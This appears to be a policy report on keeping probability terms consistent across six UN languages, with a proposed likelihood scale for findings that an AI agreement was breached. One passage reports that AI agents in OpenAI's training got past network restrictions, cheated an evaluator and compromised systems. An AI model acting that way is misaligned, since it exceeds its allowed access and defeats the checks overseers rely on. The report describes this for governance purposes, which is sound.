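States can use one language rule for a treaty and another for the decisions made under it. The ICJ's Statute has equally authentic versions, but when the court gives a judgment in both French and English, Article 39 requires it to declare which text is authoritative. An AI agreement could do the same, with six equally authentic treaty texts and one authoritative language for each finding. That would settle which version a lawyer should cite, but a mistranslated term could still mislead people reading the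 finding in another language.

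## Methods for making terms mean the same in every language

### Literal translation and back-translation

The simplest method is to translate each term literally and check the result by back-translation. One translator turns "likely" into Spanish, and another, who has not seen the English, turns the Spanish back into English. An editor then compares the two English versions and accepts the translation if they match.

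Back-translation catches gross errors. A translator who did not know the IPCC's Chinese scale would turn 不可能 into "impossible", and the editor would see that the original term was "unlikely". It can also reveal when two terms have been translated as one. For example, one Korean phrase stands for both "virtually certain" and "reasonably certain", and a translator who sees it twice will probably write the same English both times.

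A word can pass back-translation even though its strength has changed. "Likely" becomes *probable* in Spanish, *probable* comes back as "likely", and the editor sees nothing wrong. Yet the Spanish speakers tested by Bocklisch and colleagues put *probable* at 59% on average, below the IPCC's minimum of 66% for "likely". 可能 would also pass if the second translator knew the IPCC's usage, although Chinese readers put it at about 50%. A successful back-translation shows that two translators pair the same words, perhaps because they learned them from the same dictionaries, but it doesn't show what probability readers have in mind.

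Opposite terms need separate checks because they may not lie equally far from 50%. *Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles* (Willems, Albers and Smeets) reviews an older study in which "likely" averaged 72% and "unlikely" 18%, so "unlikely" was further from 50%. In another study, English speakers treated "low chance" as a synonym of "unlikely", but "high chance" as a synonym of "very likely". A Chinese scale built from "the possibility is high" and "the possibility is low" could be lopsided in the same way, even though its wording is symmetrical.

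### Printing the numbers beside the words

The word-plus-number format helped in every sample of the 24-country survey, but it clutters the text, so some organizations prefer to keep the numbers in a table. *Verbal probabilities* reports a test of whether a less intrusive format would work as well.

The 924 participants, just over half of them Australian, read eight sentences from American intelligence reports. One described the situation in Afghanistan as "very likely" to keep deteriorating. "Very unlikely" (5–20% on the American scale), "unlikely" (20–45%), "likely" (55–80%) and "very likely" (80–95%) each appeared twice. For each sentence, participants gave a lowest, best and highest estimate of the probability that the authors meant.

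The researchers randomly assigned participants to four formats and measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. They divided the length the two ranges share by the length from the lowest bound to the highest. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20% and a reader gives 1–15%, the ranges share 10 points (5% to 15%) and together span 19 (1% to 20%), so the overlap is 10/19, or 53%.

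| Format | Average overlap with official range | Best estimates inside official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Words with a link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Range appears when the cursor is over the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets after the word | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference. Fewer than half of the people who had the link to the table clicked on it, and those who did opened the table for an average of two of the eight sentences. The pop-up ranges did little better, although the instructions mentioned them. Even among people who used these aids at least once, the overlap was 44% for the table and 49% for the pop-ups, well below the figure for brackets.

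Participants in the test who saw "likely (55–80%)" could copy the numbers into their answers. The result therefore shows that readers notice a printed range and mostly accept it, but not that they would remember it a week later or use it in a decision.

A 2021 experiment with about 1,200 people in Canada and the United States gave a similar result for NATO's scale, where "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%. Participants saw the scale and then read an imaginary forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians. When the forecast gave only the word, participants barely distinguished "likely" from "unlikely", and the median estimate for each was at or very near 50%. About one in nine of these participants gave a best estimate of 50% with almost no margin on either side, which almost nobody did when the forecast included the range. The wording may have encouraged this, since the forecast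 was about whether "half" of the civilians would survive.

Some participants in the words-only group had seen a version of NATO's scale without numbers. Their best estimates agreed with the official ranges about as well as those of people who had seen the full scale. The two sets of participants differed only on a measure based on their upper and lower bounds, and that difference was small.

### Three objections to printed numbers

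Some analysts and scientists object that numbers suggest more precision than the evidence allows. From 2004 to 2011, Alan Barnes encouraged his colleagues in a Canadian intelligence unit to write numbers beside the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". According to *Verbal probabilities*, they resisted at first because percentages might look like the result of a scientific calculation. They got used to the numbers, and Barnes reported that the change made people pay more attention to the analysts' judgments.

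A printed range is no more precise than the calibrated term it explains, because "likely" means 66–100% in an IPCC report whether or not the numbers are printed beside it. The greater danger is that readers will mistake the range for a margin of error. A reader who sees "likely (66–100%)" could think that inspectors had studied this particular case and calculated a probability between those limits, when the range only defines the word "likely".

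Budescu proposes a rule that would reduce this danger. Authors would print the standard range by default but could narrow it when they had good enough evidence. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)". This would also help translators, who could copy the figures even though no language has an everyday word for 65–75%.

The format experiments suggest that readers ignore numbers mostly when they have to look them up. Even with the range printed in brackets, 18% of best estimates in the 924-person test fell outside it. People who were better with numbers followed the scale more closely, while education and country made no detectable difference. A printed range will therefore help some readers more than others in any language.

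The third objection is that overlapping ranges like the IPCC's confuse readers. The American intelligence scale has no overlaps, and readers followed it much better. In the 924-person test of that scale, 59% of best estimates fell inside the official range when the terms appeared without numbers, and 82% did when numbers were included. In the 2012 experiment with the IPCC's scale, the figures were 21% and 30%.

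But the two experiments also differed in their participants, sentences and cut-off points, so the overlaps may explain only part of the gap. Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, called for a direct comparison of overlapping and separate ranges. *Verbal probabilities* cites an experiment in which people's readings were pulled less towards 50% when they saw both ends of a range, as in "66–100%", than when they saw "> 66%". All language versions should therefore print both ends.

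### Scales built from readers' own usage

Instead of teaching readers the official ranges, a body can move the ranges to where readers already place the words. Ho and colleagues did this for four IPCC terms, using the answers of about 340 Americans who had estimated each term without a sentence around it. They found the cut-off points in two ways:

- **Peak values.** They plotted how many people chose each number as their best estimate for a term. The cut-off between two neighbouring terms is the point where their curves cross.
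- **Membership functions.** They averaged the participants' membership functions for each term. The cut-off is again where two neighbouring curves cross.

Suppose average membership in "very unlikely" falls in a straight line from 1 at 5% to 0 at 25%, and membership in "unlikely" rises from 0 to 1 over the same range. Both are 0.5 at 15%, which is the cut-off because "very unlikely" fits better below it and "unlikely" fits better above it.

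| Term | IPCC range (2007) | From peak values | From membership functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

The researchers then checked the new ranges against the estimates of British and Australian readers. According to Budescu, the consistency rate was around 40%, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. The table in the original paper gives rates of 41% to 50% for the new ranges, depending on the country and method.

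Most of the improvement probably comes from the position of the four new ranges. A wider range is easier to hit, so extra width alone could produce such a gain, but the new ranges average 25 percentage points wide, only slightly more than the IPCC's 22.

Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise with intelligence analysts. They derived ranges for seven terms from the Canadian analysts' membership functions and tested them on 27 British analysts. These ranges had a consistency rate of 79%, compared with 53% for the American official scale and 56% for the British one. Peak values reached only 58%, so it seems worth collecting full membership functions when a scale has many terms.

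Usage-based ranges have drawbacks. If "very likely" starts at 75%, the body needs another term for findings above 90%, and readers may not distinguish the two. The Canadian analysts gave "very likely" and "almost certainly" practically the same meaning. The new range for "likely" is a bigger problem. It starts at 40% or 45%, so a body could call a breach "likely" when it thought that the party had probably complied. The range starts that low because the experiment had no term for the middle of the scale, and adding one would push "likely" upwards. Ho and colleagues accept that there is "no universal lexicon", since the ranges depend on the number of terms, the method and the subject.

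### When languages give different cut-off points

Ho and colleagues worked only in English, and readers of other languages would probably produce different cut-offs. Willems and colleagues raise this problem for EFSA, which could either use the same ranges in every European language or adjust them to local usage.

Adjusting the ranges to fit usage in each language would cause trouble in an official finding. Suppose usage puts the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" at 75% in English and the boundary between their Chinese equivalents at 65%. Inspectors who settled on 70% would have to write "likely" in English and "very likely" in Chinese. A translator who saw only the English word could not choose correctly, because the English range for "likely" would lie partly above the Chinese boundary and partly below it. The two versions would also look contradictory to anyone who compared them.

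It would be safer to fix one set of ranges for all languages and then search each language for words that fit them. The ranges could still be based on usage, for example on the average of the cut-offs from the six languages, although that average would suit no language perfectly.

*A Conversion of Qualitative Probabilistic Expressions into Numerical Probabilities in Korean* shows how to find the candidate words without starting from English. The researchers collected numerical estimates for 78 Korean phrases, separated expressions of uncertainty from expressions of frequency, and sorted each set into 11 groups with similar values. In further questionnaires, participants chose the best phrase from each group, ranked the 11 winners and compared them in pairs. If researchers did this in all six official languages, translators could choose from phrases that native speakers use and find natural.

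### Choosing the word with the closest meaning

Once researchers have membership functions in two languages, they can calculate how far apart two words are. A simple measure is the average gap between the curves:

d(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |A(pᵢ) − B(pᵢ)|

A(pᵢ) and B(pᵢ) are how well words A and B fit the probability pᵢ, and n is the number of probabilities tested. A distance of 0 means the curves are identical. Participants don't need to be bilingual, because each group rates its own words against the same percentages.

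The example below uses invented membership values for the English "likely" and three candidate translations. Each curve is scaled to peak at 1. The example covers 11 probabilities from 0% to 100%, and all four words have a membership of 0 at 0%, 10% and 20%.

| Word | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | Distance from "likely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | – |
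| Candidate A | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Candidate B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Candidate C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

For candidate C, the gaps are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. They add up to 1.3, which divided by 11 gives 0.12, the smallest distance. C is slightly stronger than "likely" and about equally precise. B is so vague that it fits 50% and 90% almost as well as 70%, but someone who compared only the peaks would have chosen it because it peaks at 70%, as "likely" does.

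A translation that matches the English word can also reproduce its faults, since English speakers tend to take "likely" to mean a lower probability than intended. Researchers can avoid this by comparing each candidate with the official range instead, using a curve that is 1 from 66% to 100% and 0 everywhere else. The distances from this curve are 0.58 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.19 for C and 0.27 for "likely", so C would convey the official meaning better than the English word.

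Translators should choose the words for the whole scale together. If 很可能 ("very likely") turned out to be the best match for "likely", they would need a stronger phrase for "very likely", and so on up the scale. The goal is to minimize the total distance from the original terms while using no word twice and keeping the terms in order.

The measure also misses part of a word's meaning. Two phrases can have nearly the same curve even though one emphasizes the chance that something happened and the other emphasizes the chance that it did not. *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions* (Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten, 2003) examines how well the curve predicts this difference.

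### Matching words by rank

A simpler method matches phrases by rank, without using curves. Suppose one forecaster uses "almost certain", "probable", "a toss-up" and "doubtful", and another uses "sure to happen", "a good chance", "fifty-fifty" and "a long shot". Each ranks their own phrases from most to least likely, and an assistant pairs the phrases that have the same rank. When the first forecaster writes "probable", the second reads "a good chance".

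Psychologists tested this idea in an experiment published in 2005. The participants' vocabularies differed greatly, but phrases at the same rank had similar meanings, so much of the disagreement about probability words may come from people using different words for the same rank. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, likewise tried to reduce misunderstandings between forecasters and decision makers who use different phrases. They did this by converting words from one person's vocabulary into another's.

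Both projects dealt with differences between people, not between official languages. Converting terms between two people is easier in one respect, because each person has a single ranking of the terms, while a language has millions of speakers who may rank them differently. In the studies by Harris and colleagues, fewer than one in ten Chinese participants put all seven IPCC terms in the intended order.

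A term's rank also depends on how many terms the scale has. "Likely" is the fourth term from the top on the IPCC's full scale, the third on the American intelligence scale and the second on NATO's. A table in Fleiner and Vennekens's *Towards Effective Management of Verbal Probability Expressions* shows the same words at different levels on several official scales. Matching terms by rank therefore works only if the two scales have the same number of terms with similar spacing.

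Ranking is still useful as a quick test. A body could give readers the translated terms in random order, without definitions, and ask them to sort the terms by likelihood. If readers put the Chinese for "unlikely" below the Chinese for "exceptionally unlikely", the translators would know within a day that something was wrong.

### "Unlikely" or "a small probability"

All these methods take the English scale as given, but some of its terms may be poor choices even in English. The IPCC's terms for low probabilities are negatively worded, such as "unlikely", and readers disagree more about what they mean than about what the positive terms mean.

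Smithson and colleagues reanalysed the Illinois experiment of 2009, comparing the three sentences that used "very likely" with the three that used "very unlikely". In the control group, the average was 81% for "very likely" and 35% for "very unlikely". If people read the terms as mirror images, the second figure should have been 19%. With the official range printed in the sentence, the averages were 83% and 30%, so adding numbers did not remove the imbalance.

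The double negatives in some of these sentences cannot fully explain the pattern, because Smithson and colleagues found a similar one for terms shown without a sentence. The 924-person test partly confirmed the result. Best estimates varied more for the two negative terms, with standard deviations of about 21 percentage points compared with 13 for the positive terms, but the negative terms did not produce more regressive readings.

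In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (2020), Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota tested positive replacements, such as "a small probability" for "unlikely" and "a very small probability" for "very unlikely". In samples of 196 Americans and 198 British students, the replacements for terms below 33% conveyed about the same probabilities as the originals. The replacements had slightly higher consistency rates in most comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant.

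The wording changed decisions in a computer game in which 55 participants read landslide forecasts and decided 48 times whether to evacuate an area. They gained 20 points for a correct evacuation, lost 5 for an unnecessary one and lost 50 if they stayed and a landslide came. With a 10% risk, participants lost an average of 2.5 points by evacuating (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20) and 5 by staying (0.1 × 50), so evacuating was the better choice even when a landslide was "very unlikely".

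| Result of the decisions | Negative terms | Positive terms |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed, and a landslide came | 11% | 6% |
| Evacuated, and no landslide came | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Participants who read positive terms made more mistakes but scored more points, because they made fewer of the mistakes that lost the most points. They also said they would trust the forecaster more, and blame the forecaster less, after a landslide that caught people unprepared.

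The 2025 experiments in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* included a direct comparison of verbal probabilities with numbers. In one experiment, 802 British residents each read one of four IPCC-style statements about warming of 3°C. They estimated how many climate scientists out of 100 would agree, and said whether the statement drew their attention to the warming happening or not happening.

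| Wording | Scientists thought to agree | Readers who focused on the warming happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

"A small probability" had almost the same effect as the numerical range. Reversing the sentence to use "likely" worked no better than using "unlikely". The advantage of positive wording is limited. The four statements caused equal concern about climate change. In another experiment, the effect of positive wording on perceived agreement disappeared when the forecast was higher than people expected, and it was weak for winter rainfall in Britain, a less familiar subject.

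Positive wording can also make people too optimistic. Juanchich (2024) reported that 91% of people would recommend a treatment with "a possibility" of working, but only 58% would recommend one with "a 30–35% chance".

Choosing between negative and positive terms is difficult in a breach finding. "It is unlikely that the company exceeded the limit" suggests that the case is closed, while "there is a small probability that the company exceeded the limit" encourages another inspection. The accused state could fairly complain that the second sentence prolongs suspicion. Juanchich and colleagues recommend positive terms for climate risks but suggest negative ones may be better where false alarms do more harm than missed cases, as in criminal justice. A body that chose the wording case by case could steer its readers, so it should choose one form in advance.

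Juanchich and colleagues preferred "probability" to "chance" because most languages have a direct equivalent, whereas French *chance* means "luck". But a translator can keep the number and lose the positive tone. In English, "the likelihood is low" has no "un-" or "not", yet 86% of participants in one of the 2025 experiments completed it with a reason why the event would not happen, compared with 43% for "there is a small probability". The Japanese and Korean phrases for "unlikely" mean "the possibility is low", and a Chinese phrase built on the same model could be negative too. The experiments tested only English, so each language would need its own sentence-completion test.

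### Numbers alone

If readers' agreement on a term's meaning comes mostly from the numbers, a body could drop the words. In the 2021 experiment on NATO's scale, one group saw only "a 60–90% chance" or "a 10–40% chance". On all three of the study's measures, their estimates matched the scale as well as those of people who saw both the word and the range. In an earlier study about the side effects of a cancer treatment, people overestimated the risks more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number than when they saw the number alone.

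Numeric ranges would help a multilingual body because a finding of "a 66–100% probability" of a breach has no adverb or synonym that a translator could weaken or a lawyer could exploit. The body could also replace the standard range with its actual estimate for the case, such as 70–80%, so that readers would no longer mistake the definition of a word for a margin of error.

If the body published only numbers, journalists and ministers would still turn them into words, and the body could not control which words they chose. One newspaper might call 70% "probable" and another "almost certain". An official term beside the number would give them something to quote. Inspectors who agree that a breach is "likely" may also be unable to agree on a narrow numerical range.

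Ho and colleagues point out that numbers can also be ambiguous, since readers may take a single figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much. They recommend combining words and numbers when the evidence is not good enough for numbers alone. Researchers have tested the combined format in 17 languages, whereas the experiments that favour numbers alone used English-speaking participants.

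### The methods compared

| Method | Main evidence in its favour | Tested across languages? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation and back-translation | catches gross errors cheaply | yes; readings of official translations still differed | passes words whose strength has changed |
| Word plus number | best estimates in range rose from 59% to 82% | yes, in 17 languages | readers may take the range for a margin of error |
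| Scale built from usage | consistency of about 40%, against 26% | no | each language may give different cut-offs |
| Matching by membership function | compares vagueness as well as strength | not as a way of choosing official terms | needs a survey in every language |
| Matching by rank | people's equally ranked phrases had similar meanings | no | works only for scales of similar length and spacing |
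| Positive terms for low probabilities | fewer missed landslides; scientists seem more united | no | more false alarms; the tone may change in translation |
| Numbers alone | agreement as good as with word plus number | no | others will supply their own words |

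## A six-language procedure for findings that an AI agreement was broken

As of December 2026, no international body can declare that a state or company has broken a worldwide limit on AI development, because states have not agreed on such a limit. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, not the size of training runs, and it leaves disputes between its parties to negotiation or other peaceful means.

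### AI bodies and their probability words

The UN's nearest equivalent to the IPCC for AI is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025. In its first report (2026), the panel describes its mandate as scientific and non-political, and its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its mandate excludes military AI. The panel found "no unified deployed mechanism for risk management" across countries and noted that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification.

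The Panel uses probability words without calibrating them. For example, it writes that national security considerations "will likely restrict access" to the most powerful models, but it does not tie "likely" to a probability range in its summary or introduction. It also lists topics on which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", wording that is closer to an IPCC confidence level than to a likelihood.

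When the Panel's *Preliminary Report* came out in July 2026, its web page had the summary in all six official languages but the full text only in English and French. Someone who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could read the conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them. The next annual report is meant to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027.

In September the Panel published *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief on OpenAI's systems. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by the research organization METR and wider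 research. It made no recommendations.

The Panel also gave no probability that humans will lose control of such systems. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, quote the brief's statements that some experts dismiss outcomes such as human extinction as "highly unlikely" and that no reliable estimate is available. They object that the Panel treats corporate misconduct as a technical problem, and argue that liability for it is reason enough to act. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel says it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

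The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, also does not define its probability terms in the summary or introduction. It predicts that AI "will likely automate" many cognitive tasks, and it describes three futures as "plausible", in which progress by 2030 slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates dramatically. These futures exclude one another, so "plausible" cannot mean "more likely than not" here. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN's language rules do not apply to it because it is not a UN document. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel, which should make a common scale easier to arrange.

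Several recent proposals would create limits that somebody could break. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called in September for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). He also told the Human Rights Council that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Later that month, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

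Lawyers and researchers have taken up the same question:

- Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, want urgent legal efforts to regulate AI.
- Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on development and deployment can be verified and independently audited.
- Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine what the United States and China could verify about each other's commitments.

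Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis.

These proposals mainly cover what to limit and how to check it. No known proposal includes a six-language likelihood scale for AI findings.

### A short scale, agreed before any case

The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from climate, intelligence, accounting and weapons reports. Nobody has tried it as a whole.

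States would annex a scale of five calibrated terms to their agreement. The table shows one possible scale, with candidate wordings for the reader tests.

| Range | English | French | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | very likely | très probable | muy probable | весьма вероятно | 可能性很高 | مرجّح إلى حد كبير |
| 66–89% | likely | probable | probable | вероятно | 可能性较高 | مرجّح |
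| 35–65% | about as likely as not | à peu près aussi probable qu'improbable | más o menos tan probable como improbable | примерно так же вероятно, как и нет | 可能性约为一半 | متساوي الاحتمال تقريباً |
| 11–34% | unlikely | peu probable | poco probable | маловероятно | 可能性较低 | ضعيف الاحتمال |
| 0–10% | very unlikely | très peu probable | muy poco probable | очень маловероятно | 可能性很低 | ضعيف الاحتمال جداً |

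The Chinese terms describe the possibility as very high, fairly high, about half, fairly low and very low, so none of them should sound like "impossible". The two lowest Arabic terms mean "of weak probability" and "of very weak probability", which avoids the IPCC's ambiguous Arabic phrase for "very unlikely".

Inspectors would round their estimate to a whole percentage before choosing a term, so no number would fall into two ranges. The scale is symmetrical, so if a breach is "likely" (66–89%), compliance is "unlikely" (11–34%).

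The agreement would state its thresholds as numbers. For example, consultations would start when inspectors put the probability of a breach at "66% or more", not when they found it "likely". A translator's choice of word could then no longer move the threshold, as it did in the Chinese text on investigations of chemical attacks in Syria.

Inspectors who could not estimate a probability would write "no estimate", a label outside the scale. Without this label, they might use the middle term to mean that they did not know.

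A finding should also state how good the evidence is. For safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends a diagram that shows the quality of the evidence and of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and a numerical confidence level. Agreement would count as high only if the assessors had different incentives. In a breach finding, the assessors could be inspectors from rival states.

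### Testing the words on readers

Before states approved the scale, researchers would test each language's wordings on about 200 members of the public and 50 officials, or about 1,500 people in all. Participants would read the terms in sentences about an AI agreement, without seeing the ranges, and estimate what probability the inspectors meant.

The margin of error for a share, such as the share who answer "0%", is at most about 7 percentage points with 200 people and 14 with 50 officials. The officials' results would therefore reveal a serious misunderstanding but not a small one. Officials alone would also be a poor sample because of the substantial mismatches that *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes between how expert panels and the public interpret probability words.

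A set of wordings would pass if it met three conditions:

- The median estimate for each term is no more than 5 points outside its range.
- The medians are in the right order.
- No more than 10% of readers take any term except "very unlikely" to mean 0%.

The last condition is needed because a word can have a high consistency rate and still sound like "impossible". The cut-offs are judgments, and negotiators could set stricter ones.

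Published estimates give a rough idea of which existing terms would meet the first condition.

| Wording | Proposed range | Published estimate without a range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "very likely" | 90–100% | 86% | passes, 4 points short |
| English "likely" | 66–89% | 67% | passes |
| Spanish *muy probable* | 90–100% | 86% | passes, 4 points short |
| Spanish *probable* | 66–89% | 59% | fails, 7 points short |
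| Chinese 很可能 (IPCC's "very likely") | 90–100% | 70% | fails, 20 points short |
| Chinese 可能 (IPCC's "likely") | 66–89% | 50% | fails, 16 points short |

The estimates come from different kinds of studies, and the Spanish ones come from only 21 speakers. English "very unlikely" would fail if judged by the 33% estimate from the Illinois experiment but pass if judged by the average of about 12% from earlier studies. There are no known published estimates for the Russian terms, so a test would add the most information for Russian.

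If a term failed, the researchers would look for a better word and keep the range the same. For the top range in Chinese, they could also test 极有可能, which did well in the tile game.

### From one estimate to six texts

Each inspector would write down a probability before the group discussed the case. The group would then agree on one estimate, or take the median if it could not agree, and enter the matching range into the drafting software. The software would insert the approved term and its range in all six languages every time the finding appeared. Translators could adapt grammatical endings but not change the term or the numbers.

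The sentences containing these terms would also follow fixed rules. Each would contain one claim, so that a single "likely" could not cover four claims in English and only one in Chinese. Each would give the probability that a breach occurred, never the probability that the party complied. Inspectors would not use "may" or "possible" in a finding.

The locked list should include words that suggest intention. In its September brief, the Panel used "cheat" and "try" as shorthand for the agents' observable behaviour and explained that the words did not imply humanlike minds. Tucker and colleagues think the Panel failed to keep to that explanation. A translation could easily keep the accusation in such a word but lose the explanation, which would matter in deciding whether a developer had hidden a training run or an agent had done so unprompted.

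Next, a reviewer for each language and two of the inspectors would compare the findings line by line. They would check that every version applied the term to the same claim and that no negative had changed its meaning. Software can confirm that the numbers match, but people have to read the sentences. The Panel's first report describes machine translations into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

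The accused party would receive the findings two days before publication, in whichever official language it chose. It could report a language error but could not delay the release or contest the substance at that stage.

The body would then publish all six versions at the same time. If a training run was still under way, it could release a single page of findings in all six languages and add the full report by a fixed date. The Panel's first report shows that a short text in all six languages can come out before the full one, and why the full text needs a deadline.

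### Corrections and the governing version

If any version had the wrong term or range, the body would issue a correction in all six languages. The corrected text would have its own version number, and the old one would stay online. The Panel already promises to list earlier versions of its September brief. A correction could fix a translation, but changing the inspectors' estimate would require a new finding.

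The six texts of the annexed scale would be equally authentic. Within a finding, the printed range would prevail over the word beside it. If the ranges differed between language versions, the version the inspectors adopted would prevail, and the finding's cover would name its language.

The steps do not all have equally good support:

| Step | Basis | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Range printed at every use | evidence from 17 languages | many readers still give estimates outside the range |
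| Tests on native readers | evidence; they exposed the problems with 不可能 and 可能 | hardly any data on officials |
| Ranges that do not overlap | partial evidence from the American intelligence scale | nobody has compared the two kinds of scale directly |
| Locked terms | indirect evidence from official translations that departed from their own scales | no experiment with calibrated terms |
| Separate estimates by inspectors | judgment | no test with breach findings |
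| Joint language check | judgment, modelled partly on accounting standards | reviewers may miss what ordinary readers understand |
| Simultaneous release | judgment | cost in delay unknown |
| Corrections and governing version | legal judgment | no tribunal has applied such rules to a likelihood scale |

### A developer above the limit

In a hypothetical agreement, states limit the training of any AI model to 10²⁶ operations and start consultations at a 66% probability of a breach. Inspectors learn that a developer ran 50,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of up to 10¹⁵ operations per second. At full capacity, the chips would have performed about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but real training uses only part of that capacity. The developer broke the limit if all the chips worked on one model and averaged more than about 26% of capacity.

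The inspectors use network records to estimate a 97% probability that the chips worked on one model. They use similar training runs to estimate a 95% probability that, if the chips did, their utilization was above 26%. Multiplying the two gives a 92% probability that both are true, so the inspectors publish the finding that it is "very likely (90–100%)" that the developer trained a model above the agreed limit.

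Suppose first that the range was missing and that the Chinese text used the IPCC's term, 很可能.

| | English "very likely" | Chinese 很可能 |
|---|---|---|
| Median reading of the word alone | 86% | 70% |
| Margin above the 66% threshold | 20 points | 4 points |
| Readers who would put it below 66% | at most about a quarter | roughly two in five |
| Median reading with the range printed | 90% | no separate estimate known |

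The typical reader in either language would expect consultations to start, but the Chinese reader would put the probability much closer to the threshold. The figure of two in five is a rough estimate. It assumes that answers follow a bell curve around 70%, with the middle half covering 26 points, the average for the terms in the study of Chinese students. The 16-point gap between the medians is also approximate, because the English readers saw whole sentences about the climate and the Chinese readers saw single words.

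A finding one step lower would cause more trouble, because the typical English reader would put "likely" just above the threshold and the typical Chinese reader would put 可能 well below it. The two sides could disagree about whether the finding met the condition for consultations.

Printing the range lets both sides see that 90% is above 66%, however they interpret the words. It would improve readers' own estimates less, since most people in the 17-language survey still gave a number outside the printed range. But someone who reads "very likely (90–100%)" as 80% would still agree that consultations should start.

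Suppose the inspectors also examined whether the developer's government knew about the training run, and found this "unlikely (11–34%)". The finding partly clears the government but leaves a chance of up to about one in three that it knew. If the Chinese version used 不可能 without the range, it would mean in everyday Chinese that the government could not have known. About half of the Chinese students tested on the word took it that way.

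Another state might then ask to interview officials, citing the English text, and the government might refuse, citing the Chinese text, and both would be quoting accurately.

Printing "不可能（11–34%）" would expose the mistake, because 不可能 means "impossible", and something impossible cannot have a probability of 11%. The reader tests should have removed 不可能 before this case, and the locked list would have kept a translator from putting it back.

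### Objections to the procedure

States may prefer vague words because a vague finding lets governments with different interests accept the same text and lets an accused state change course without admitting much. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence.

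States that agree on a scale for probability words can still keep their flexibility in how they respond to a finding. An agreement could start with private consultations when a breach is judged 66% likely and leave sanctions to a later political decision. If states settle the scale before any case arises, they also do not yet know which word will work against them, and each may one day be the accuser.

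That reply works less well for the United States and China, the two states that matter most. According to the Panel's first report, companies in these countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Both governments can predict that findings will mostly concern their own companies, and either may decide that it gains more from vagueness than from clear findings about the other.

Using numbers could also lead to bargaining over a single percentage point. Suppose five inspectors estimate the probability of a breach at 60%, 64%, 67%, 72% and 80%. The median is 67%, so consultations start. If someone persuades the third inspector to say 64%, the median falls to 64% and consultations do not start.

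Negotiators bargain over words too, as they did over "extremely unlikely" in the WHO–China study of the origins of COVID-19. Recording the estimates before any discussion and keeping governments out of the decision would leave fewer opportunities for pressure. Publishing all five estimates without names would show how close the case was. These steps would not remove the incentive to influence the inspector with the middle estimate, and a threshold makes that incentive stronger. Inspectors whose governments can end their careers may also adjust their estimates before recording them.

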